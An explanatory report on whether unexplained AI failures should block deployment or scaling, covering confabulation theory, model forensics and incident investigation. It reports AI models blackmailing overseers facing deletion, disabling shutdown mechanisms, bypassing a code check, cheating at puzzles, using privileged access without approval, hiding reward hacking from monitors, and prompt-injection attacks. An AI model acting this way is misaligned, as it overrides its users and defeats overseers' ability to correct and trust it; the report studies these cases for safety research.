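# Should known but unexplained failures block the deployment or scaling of AI models?

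## The question and the terms it needs

AI companies often know that a model fails in a particular way before anyone can explain why. The most familiar example is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that confidently states invented facts. Its developer has measured how often this happens and has some ideas about the cause, but no full explanation. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model and whether to train a larger one, in which the same failure might fade or turn up somewhere more dangerous.

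OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 with o3, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about publicly known people, o3 gave invented answers 33% of the time, against 16% for its predecessor o1. It also gave more correct answers, 59% against 47%. In its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, OpenAI wrote that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and added, "More research is needed to understand the cause of these results." It released the model anyway. Outsiders could do little to check the numbers. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote that month that he could find no further details of the test.

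The failure is less common in newer models, but it still occurs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than the model before it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first in a test of factual recall in mid-2026 but only 15th on a measure of how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance.

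### Why there is no faulty line to look up

Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction telling o3 to make up a birthplace. In ordinary software, somebody would have. If a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, a programmer wrote that feature, and if the tip goes to the wrong driver, another programmer can find the code responsible. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) to show how differently language models come about. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

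The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how AI models are developed in stages. A model starts as a network with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, developers feed it billions or trillions of examples, mostly text in the case of a language model, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights each time the model predicts the next word badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it isn't yet a good assistant.

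In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces an answer or attempts a task and receives a score. The score may reflect human raters' preferences or an automatic check that a sum or a piece of code is correct. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers alternate between training the model this way and testing it until the results look good enough.

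Engineers choose the data, the design of the network and the scoring, but training produces the mechanism that generates the answers. When engineers inspect the model, they find billions of numbers. They can change the training and see whether the failure becomes rarer, but they can't infer from a lower failure rate alone why it fell or whether it will stay low in the next model.

### Failures and gates

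A *failure mode* is a repeatable way in which a system goes wrong. For example, a tendency to supply false birth dates for obscure people is a failure mode because a tester can reproduce it, whereas a single false birth date is just an error. An *unexplained failure* is a failure mode that people have recorded but whose cause they have not established well enough to predict or remove the failure.

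A *gate* is a rule that forbids a step until a stated condition holds, and the *release condition* is what somebody has to show before a closed gate opens. "Release" here refers to opening the gate, not to releasing a product, so a gate on a training run has a release condition too. "No launch until the rate of invented answers on this test falls below 5%" requires a measurement. "No launch until researchers can make the failure come and go by altering its cause" requires an explanation, and a developer could meet the first condition without being close to meeting the second. A gate with no release condition stops the step indefinitely, and if the condition is vague, the people in charge can open the gate whenever they feel ready.

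A gate can block three different decisions.

Public release is the obvious form of deployment, where the people at risk are mostly users, who may believe a false answer and act on it. A company can withdraw the model later if it runs it only on its own computers, but not once it has published the weights for anyone to download.

*Deployment* means putting a model to use, whether publicly or inside the company that developed it. Internal use can also be risky, because developers now run their models as agents that write code and operate computer systems, sometimes with a good deal of access. OpenAI found that Astra, in simulated engineering work at the company, still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, although rarely and less often than its predecessor. Before letting staff use Astra widely as a coding agent, the company required it to pass alignment evaluations (tests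 of whether a model acts as its developers intend) that could block its use, and then restricted its deployment for an initial period. It also paused internal work that did not meet the new safeguards. Outsiders usually see very little of internal deployment.

The third decision is whether to begin the next training run. *Scaling* means training a more capable model with more computing power, data or reinforcement learning. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage that gives the length as at least six weeks and the purpose as better security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay,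 so this was not a gate on a particular unexplained failure, but it does show a leading developer holding back this step separately from the other two. A gate on training can't rely on tests of the model it concerns, because that model doesn't exist yet.

A company can make these decisions separately. It might sell its current model with a warning while delaying the next training run, or continue training while keeping the current model off the market. Training and use have also become a little less distinct, because models now take actions on computers during training and testing. OpenAI tightened its controls on both after a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

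### "Confabulation" and "hallucination"

Most people, including most researchers, call the invention of facts *hallucination*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it *confabulation*. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a voluntary guide to twelve risks of generative AI, defines confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The term also covers answers that stray from material the user supplied or contradict what the model wrote earlier in the same exchange.

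NIST explains the choice in a footnote. Some commenters had objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to a machine, which NIST treats as a risk in its own right. In its April 2024 draft, NIST had made this objection itself and had also mentioned a worry that the usual words imply consciousness and deliberate deceit.

The draft linked to a short article by Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), *Hallucination or Confabulation*, which draws on psychiatry to argue for "confabulation" over "hallucination". A patient who hallucinates has a sensory experience with no external cause. A language model has no sensory experiences, so it can't mistake one for reality. A patient who confabulates, as sometimes happens in dementia or after a brain injury, produces a story with false details without recognizing them as false. Smith and colleagues thought "confabulation" fit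 language models much better, but granted that fewer people know the word.

The term is still a metaphor. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist* (2026) argues that the resemblance is in observable behavior, the filling of gaps with something coherent, and that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. The term is best used to describe what users see, without implying a cause.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random number that starts the process. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. By this definition, a model isn't confabulating if it repeats a common misconception every time or gives a false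 answer in pursuit of a reward, because different mechanisms produce those errors.

From here on, this report uses "confabulation" in NIST's broad sense, which is more useful for discussing what reaches users. But the narrower definition reveals a difficulty in writing release conditions. If several mechanisms share one name, researchers might explain only the easiest one, and a condition that required just "an explanation of confabulation" could then allow release too early.

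### Unexplained, unknown and unfixed

NIST separates risks that nobody has identified from risks that people know about but find hard to estimate. Unexplained failures belong with the known risks, because someone has seen the failure, named it and probably counted it. No gate can refer to a failure that nobody has seen yet, so developers can at most require broad testing and hope it finds the failure. A gate on unexplained failures is therefore a fairly modest proposal, since nobody would have to prove that a model has no undiscovered faults.

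A failure can also have a known cause but no fix. Prompt injection comes close to this. An attacker plants an instruction in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads it while working carries it out. In outline, this happens because the attacker's text reaches the model together with the text the model is supposed to work on, and existing safeguards only partly prevent it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, tried 1,810 selected injections on Astra with its safeguards running and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone might well want to block a release over that risk, but their case would rest on the size of the harm, and understanding the failure better might not help much.

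The boundary between explained and unexplained failures isn't sharp, because "well enough to predict it or remove it" is a matter of degree. Even prompt injection is only partly explained, since nobody can list in advance the wordings that will get past Astra. Confabulation is also partly explained. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that it "need not be mysterious" and trace it to statistical error and to scoring that rewards guessing, while *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) emphasizes how often facts occur in the training data. A developer in 2026 can therefore explain a good deal about why its model invents facts, but doesn't yet know enough to predict the next case.

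### The argument for a gate

The argument for blocking deployment or scaling over an unexplained failure has four premises. If all four hold for a given failure and a given step, the developer should not take that step until it has explained the failure or has adequate *containment*, which means limiting the harm a failure can do without removing its cause.

1. **The failure could be grave at the next step.** What matters is the harm it could do once more people rely on the model, or once a more capable model has it, and this may be far worse than anything so far. An invented detail in a casual chat is a nuisance. NIST's example of something worse is an invented detail in a summary of a patient's records, which could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, has the extreme case in mind, in which the next stage of AI development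 could destroy humanity if safety work has not kept up. The premise doesn't require anything that drastic.

2. **Testing alone cannot bound the failure there.** A *bound* is an upper limit on how often a failure happens, supported by test data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. OpenAI attached a similar caution to its tests of Astra's alignment: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

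3. **Without an explanation, nobody can project the failure there.** *Projection* means inferring from one model how a failure will behave in a larger or different one. Amodei's version of the thought is that people who do not understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behavior the developers never intended, and so struggle to rule it out.

4. **Waiting would bring an explanation or containment, at a cost below the harm avoided.** If *p* is the chance that waiting produces one or the other, *H* the harm that this would prevent and *C* the cost of the delay, the premise says that *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. The cost includes the benefits that people go without in the meantime. Carlsmith, who favors restraint, adds others, among them lost ground to authoritarian governments and a concentration of power in whoever enforces the delay.

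Each premise rules out an alternative to the gate. If the worst plausible outcome is mild, a developer can release the model and correct its mistakes as they appear. If tests can show that the failure stays within an acceptable limit, nobody needs to know its cause. A reliable forecast from smaller models would serve much the same purpose for a training run. The argument also needs the fourth premise, because a developer that waits and learns nothing will face the same decision later and will have lost the benefits of acting sooner.

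## What counts as explaining a failure

People call a failure "explained" when they know very different amounts about it. An engineer who knows that a model breaks a rule mostly on long tasks knows something useful, but much less than one who can identify the training data that taught the model to break it and remove the failure by retraining without that data. If developers must explain a failure before they can deploy or scale a model, everyone involved needs to know what counts as an explanation.

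A full explanation of a failure identifies its cause and predicts new cases, and someone has confirmed it by changing the cause and seeing the failure change. Most of what developers know about their models' failures doesn't meet this standard, though much of it is still useful.

### A ladder of knowledge

It helps to rank what people know about a failure by what it lets an engineer do:

1. Someone has recorded the failure and can reproduce it.
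2. Testers know which conditions trigger it.
3. Researchers have found a mechanism inside the model that produces it.
4. They have traced its origin in training.
5. Their account has survived an intervention and predicted new cases.

An engineer who has only a record of failures can count them. OpenAI was roughly at this stage with o3's invented answers. It could warn users and check the next model for the same problem, but it couldn't predict which question would next lead o3 to make up an answer.

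Knowing what triggers a failure lets engineers keep the model away from those conditions, or concentrate testing and monitoring on them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a July 2026 post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles. Changing the prompt did little to stop it, but most of the cheating went away when the model played against a human. But testers only learn about the conditions they thought to try.

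An engineer who knows the mechanism behind a failure can monitor more than the model's output. OpenAI looked for the mechanism behind emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly in general. It found a pattern corresponding to a "misaligned persona" in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. An engineer can monitor such a pattern or try to suppress it, and may detect a problem while the answers still look normal.

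If researchers can trace a failure to its origin in training, the developer can fix the cause instead of patching the finished model. The interpretability company Goodfire did this with OLMo 2, a family of models released with saved copies from intermediate stages of training. Goodfire compared the copies and found that a harmful behavior appeared during a stage that trains the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. It ranked the pairs by how much they seemed to contribute to the behavior, removed the top 30,000 and repeated the stage from the same starting point. The retrained model gave fewer harmful responses to 120 prompts that Goodfire had held back for the test.

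Only a tested account of a failure supports a forecast about a model or setting that nobody has examined. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) in its own coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated ways. If that account is right, the same thing should happen elsewhere. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, outside Anthropic's environments, and found some of the effect, as the title suggests. A partial result like this is very useful to someone planning a training run because it begins to show where the account fails.

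The levels of explanation can be reached in any order. An engineer can confirm by experiment what triggers a failure without knowing its mechanism, and researchers know more about the origin of confabulation than about its triggers. A release condition should therefore state which kind of knowledge it requires. Knowing the triggers may be enough to contain a failure in the current model, but it is weak support for a new training run, because the next model may have different triggers.

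### Where to stop looking for a root cause

Each cause of a failure has a cause of its own. Suppose a prompt injection on a web page leads an AI agent to send a customer's private data to a stranger. The attacker's text reached the model because the developer's software didn't clean the input, and that software was in use because somebody at the company decided to ship it.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into three kinds of factors. System factors are choices in training and design, contextual factors are the conditions and inputs the agent meets, and cognitive errors are breakdowns in how it takes in information, decides or acts. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of an incident, but they arise from the other two. The scheme draws on accident investigation. Aviation investigators use a similar one to trace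 a pilot's error back through supervision to the habits of the whole organization.

No cause in the chain is inherently the root cause. When it is unclear how to classify a factor, Ezell and colleagues put it in whichever category best helps people find a fix. In the case of the leaked data, the developer can clean the inputs and whoever runs the agent can block the malicious sites, so both causes are worth finding.

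This is sensible advice for preventing repeats, but it's a bit too lenient as a condition for release, since a company under pressure can stop at whichever cause is easiest to fix. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This explains Grok's behavior, and undoing the change removes the cause, but it doesn't explain how the change reached the public. Anyone worried about another such change would have to investigate the company as well as the model.

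Sometimes a failure has no single root cause. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI hypothesized that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, may have caused the problem in combination. If so, it makes little sense to single out one of them as the cause.

A workable rule is to stop investigating a failure once a test has confirmed the explanation and the explanation would let someone prevent the failure at the step being decided on. A developer putting the same model back into service can stop at a confirmed trigger, but one about to train a successor has to investigate the original training, because whatever produced the failure the first time may produce it again. Regulators have been vague about this. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause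 analysis" of serious incidents, but the EU had not described how to do one.

### Plausible explanations and tested ones

A false explanation can fit everything people have already seen. In one set of experiments, models facing deletion blackmailed the humans responsible, which looks like self-preservation. But the prompt also told the model to analyze what its situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate. The obvious story had seemed convincing because nobody had yet given it a chance to fail. (The remaining 18% still needs an explanation.)

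The model's own explanation of its behavior is no more reliable. Aditya and Gerson, two researchers in the MATS training program for AI safety, asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The files showed that the company's main client was using its product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. It gave many legal, financial and ethical reasons at once. Ethics wasn't the reason it gave most often, but removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change.

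Aditya and Gerson then varied who would receive the email. The model disclosed the problem to the company's board in 88% of runs, to a reporter in 29%, to a regulator in 23% and to landlords in 11%. If its motive were purely ethical, we would expect more even rates, and if it wanted public accountability, we would expect higher rates for the reporter and the regulator. The recipient's financial stake seems to matter too, which few people would have guessed from the reasons the model gave.

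### Model forensics step by step

Researchers have started calling this kind of work *model forensics*. It has practical value because the right response to a failure depends on the cause. Suppose a company catches its coding agent deleting the software that monitors the agent. If the agent was confused, perhaps trying to speed up a slow program, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them will probably be enough. If the agent was evading oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs something much more robust and expensive.

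The July 2026 post calls a bad action a *mistake* if the AI system caused harm without realizing it, and *misalignment* if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. It lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have benign explanations. These were chosen to show that alarming behavior can have a benign explanation, so they can't be used to estimate how often an alarm is justified. "Benign" also refers only to motive. In one of the ten, a model took overly aggressive actions because it was eager to finish the user's task, and a gate might well need to stop that behavior.

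An investigator starts by reading many of a reasoning model's chains of thought, which it writes out before acting, by hand to see how it interpreted its situation. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the post, treats the chain of thought as a rich source of hypotheses, but not always a faithful account of what drives the behavior. The investigator then works out what each hypothesis predicts, changes one feature of the prompt or the environment, runs the task many times and compares how often the behavior occurs. In a long run, restarting the model from different points can help find the turn at which things went wrong. Because nobody can look up the true motive, the standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

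The post works through an example with Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot, the company that makes K2.5. The researchers gave it a small task in a software project. It had to install an automatic check for type errors (places where code handles one kind of data as if it were another), add a marker file and commit the file, meaning save it to the project's official record. The project was already full of type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could fix all the errors, which was tedious, or get around the check, which broke its instructions. It got around the check in 13% of runs.

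The model's reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work and claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's. That suggested laziness, shorthand here for a tendency to choose whatever takes less effort. But the model might also have misinterpreted the task as one where it wasn't supposed to fix the errors.

Reducing the number of errors steadily reduced the workarounds, as expected if effort is the cause. If the cause is a misunderstanding, the model should at least sometimes advise against fixing the errors when someone describes the situation to it in the third person, but it never did.

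This is fairly good evidence that the workarounds weren't a mistake. It is harder to find out whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. The researchers reasoned that a model aware of its wrongdoing would try to hide it, so they let Kimi choose how broadly a reviewer would check its work. A narrow review would miss the workaround. If Kimi was covering up, it should have picked the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work, but the researchers never saw this.

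That result is much weaker than the other two. Kimi might have recognized the exercise as a test, or failed to see that a narrow review would hide anything. It might also have known that it was breaking the rules but been unwilling to conceal it. The post concludes that the laziness is real and finds no substantial evidence of misalignment, but concedes that this could easily be wrong. Giving the same choice to a model known to cover its tracks would help, because if that model didn't choose the narrow review either, the test couldn't detect concealment.

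*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses another behavioral test of purpose, taken from earlier work by Ward and colleagues. The tester guarantees the outcome in advance and sees whether the behavior changes. For example, if a user reports a heart attack, GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If it gives different advice once the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, then the purpose of the first answer was to get the user to call one.

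The same approach gave a cleaner result in a case of apparent resistance to shutdown. Models working through math problems had disabled the mechanism that would have turned them off, even when they were instructed not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected that this behavior, which many people would see as self-preservation, arose because the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and the models weren't told which took priority. When they made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the behavior disappeared.

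For an engineer, this is about the best explanation available without looking inside the model, because the experiment provides a fix as well as a diagnosis. It is slightly less conclusive about the cause, since a clearer order is also a firmer one and might override a weak tendency to keep running. Still, a drive for self-preservation that one clarification can overcome is weak.

### What METR wants investigators to find out

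Outsiders could study Kimi this closely because its weights are public, but with the leading closed models they depend on whatever the company chooses to share. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Shortly afterward, on July 28, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, published a proposal for investigating such incidents. METR had already documented 44 cases across the industry in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

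According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers should first establish what happened: which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They should find out whether the agent tried to deceive people and whether copies of the model colluded. METR also wants to know whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which researchers can't learn from logs and would have to test with new experiments.

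In the other half of the proposal, METR asks about causes, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behavior, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the root cause. The question about countermeasures is the closest of all METR's questions to a release condition, because answering it means testing a fix against an account of the cause.

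Explaining a failure takes a lot of access. Investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the original environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with automated classifiers, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. For the most thorough work, METR would like developers to retrain models with parts of the data removed. Ezell and colleagues ask for much the same material, plus information about the agent's tools, and note that existing incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack the chain of thought.

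METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. Three researchers completed METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a first attempt at investigating the OpenAI incident, within a month.

### Why some failures resist explanation

Even with full access, investigators can't determine a model's motive from its behavior alone, because many motives can lead to the same action, including some a human investigator wouldn't think of. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 making up web search results after testers had planted fake defamatory material about the company in the real ones. Closer inspection showed that the model had taken the planted text for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore, although it had looked like it was deceiving users to protect Anthropic.

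One cause can also mask another. In the surveillance email experiment, changing the client's country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the whistleblowing rate from 18% to 13% after Aditya and Gerson had removed several stronger influences. An investigator who tested one factor at a time would have ruled out the country as a cause.

It isn't clear that models always have motives in the ordinary sense. One part of a network might drive an action while another part represents it as wrong. The July 2026 post avoids this problem by counting as a motive any simple factor that helps explain a model's behavior across many contexts. That definition is probably enough for a gate, which depends more on predicting behavior than on a theory of machine psychology. Identifying motives will get harder with more capable models, because a competent model with a motive to misbehave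 would do so where its behavior had a plausible innocent explanation.

Investigators will be unable to repeat many incidents properly. They need at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and even then the agent may have used live websites that have since changed. A language model could simulate those websites, but the experiment would then only approximate the incident. Models also respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier research that identifies this variation as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did.

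Measuring failure rates gets around some of this, but it takes many runs. An investigator who repeats a task with a 13% failure rate ten times has about a one in four chance of never seeing the failure. Showing that a change has cut the rate in half takes roughly 300 runs with the change and 300 without, by ordinary statistical standards. That is practical for a coding chore, but not for something that happened once, over several days, on other people's servers.

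The method also depends on models continuing to write down reasoning that people can learn from. OpenAI warned in its work on emergent misalignment that reading chains of thought may not stay useful. Developers can also make the reasoning less informative through training. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which penalizing a model for reasoning about reward hacking led it to hide the behavior. Even with an automatic monitor that correctly answered any yes-or-no question about a model, the investigator would still have to think of the right question. With Opus 4.5, few people would have thought to ask whether the model believed it was under attack.

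## How far confabulation has been explained

Confabulation is probably the best-studied failure of language models, so it is a good test of how much explanation a developer can expect to have when deciding whether to deploy or scale a model. Researchers understand fairly well how it arises in pretraining. They have a plausible but barely tested account of why later training leaves so much of it, and they have found parts of the mechanism in a few small or older models.

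### What pretraining makes hard to avoid

Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that a calibrated pretrained model will state some falsehoods, whatever its design and however clean its data. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, as when it rains on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result by connecting the task of writing true statements to the task of recognizing them.

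Imagine a pile of statements about birthdays. Half are true ones from the training data and half are random plausible falsehoods, and somebody has to sort them. Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible falsehoods, we set a cutoff at 1/|E| and label everything above it true. A model that sorts badly must then also write badly:

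error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the cutoff. The 2 comes from the make-up of the pile. Each falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model writes each falsehood above the cutoff with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. True statements below the cutoff also add about twice their share of the pile to the model's error rate. A calibrated model gives everything below the cutoff roughly the right total probability, and since the true statements there can receive very little of it, the rest goes to falsehoods.

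For birthdays the correction terms are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percent. δ should be small too, because if the model could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down, pretraining would already have made that change. A model that sorts 10% of the pile wrongly will therefore produce false birthdays in roughly 20% or more of its outputs.

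Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as with spelling, and hopeless for a birthday that the training data never mentions. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how much the training data is missing, based on the share of facts that appear in it exactly once. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, about a fifth of her next sightings will be of species new to her. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

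The approximation is less accurate when there is little data, because the full bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this term is 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed 20% to about 8%. With a hundred million, it is only 1.5 points.

Some errors called confabulations have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models read text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes it hard to count letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat mistakes in their training data, although the proof shows that perfect data would not be enough to prevent errors.

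Vempala, presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues in a talk, called this explanation "entirely theoretical". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the theory published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that later experiments have largely confirmed the link between facts seen only once, calibration and false answers.

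*Innovation* (2026) raises the more philosophical objection that the original Kalai–Vempala framework has no notion of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The 2025 version divides statements into valid ones and errors but takes the division as given. That seems fine for birthdays but less so for a biography or a legal argument.

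Invented citations are a more practical problem for the theory. People publicize their papers, so most titles should appear in the training data many times, but false references are among the best-known confabulations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. Invented citations don't contradict their bound, which is only a minimum, but the theory leaves this large class of errors mostly unexplained.

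The bound also applies only to models that have been pretrained but not trained further. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else would never confabulate. The proof doesn't cover such a program because it would be badly calibrated. The theory therefore explains why confabulation starts, but the developer still has to explain why it persists after the training meant to remove it.

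### Why later training leaves so much of it

Kalai and colleagues blame confabulation on the way the field grades its models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and abstaining has none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little.

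Ranking models by accuracy can favor a model that makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before answering. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) If a model is 60% sure, the expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80% the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer. At exactly 75% the expected score is 0, the same as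 for abstaining. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. When the scoring was stated in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

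Without the safeguard, however, all four models in the same experiment scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely, and each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake evidently doesn't make it a good judge of its own confidence.

Ordinary scoring clearly rewards guessing, but it is much less certain that this is the main reason deployed models confabulate. The experiment showed which method scores best under each rule, but it didn't retrain a model under the new rule, which is the change that should reduce confabulation if the explanation is right. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether wrong answers lose points, then comparing them on questions from a different field. There is also some evidence that other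 factors matter, because Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, while most benchmarks kept rewarding guesses.

### The case of o3

OpenAI could not explain o3's invented answers in April 2025, five months before the first version of this account appeared. It had expected o4-mini, released alongside o3, to do poorly because smaller models know less, but o3's result was a surprise.

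The scoring argument makes OpenAI's results less puzzling. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported that o3 was right 49% of the time and hallucinated 51% of the time, which leaves no questions that it declined to answer. o1 was right 47% of the time and hallucinated 44% of the time, so it seems to have declined about 9% of the questions. If OpenAI calculated both rates the same way on PersonQA, then o1 declined 37% of those questions and o3 only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 would then have given 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

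Whether that was an improvement depends on the price of an error. Per 100 PersonQA questions, the two models would score as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 47 | 31 | −1 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 59 | 26 | −40 |

A company selecting for accuracy would prefer o3, but it would prefer o1 if it deducted even one point per error. We would expect this if training had rewarded guessing. But o3 differed from o1 in many ways, and the system card includes no experiment that varied only the scoring. By the standard of the previous section, this explanation is still only plausible. OpenAI has since retired o3, so the answer no longer matters in practice.

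### Familiar names

Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the model. They search its activations for *features*, patterns that correspond to something a person can name, then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the output changes. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Ferrando and colleagues, reported features that track whether a model recognizes a person or a film. Manipulating these features made the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't. The researchers found the features using the pretrained model, but the same features also affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that later training repurposed an existing mechanism.

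Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced more of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They prompted it for the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about. Without the chat format, the model completed the prompt with "pickleball". In a chat, it apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him.

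The apology is the default response because a group of "can't answer" features switches on for practically any chat question. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. When the model recognizes a name, such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" group and the model replies "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by artificially activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

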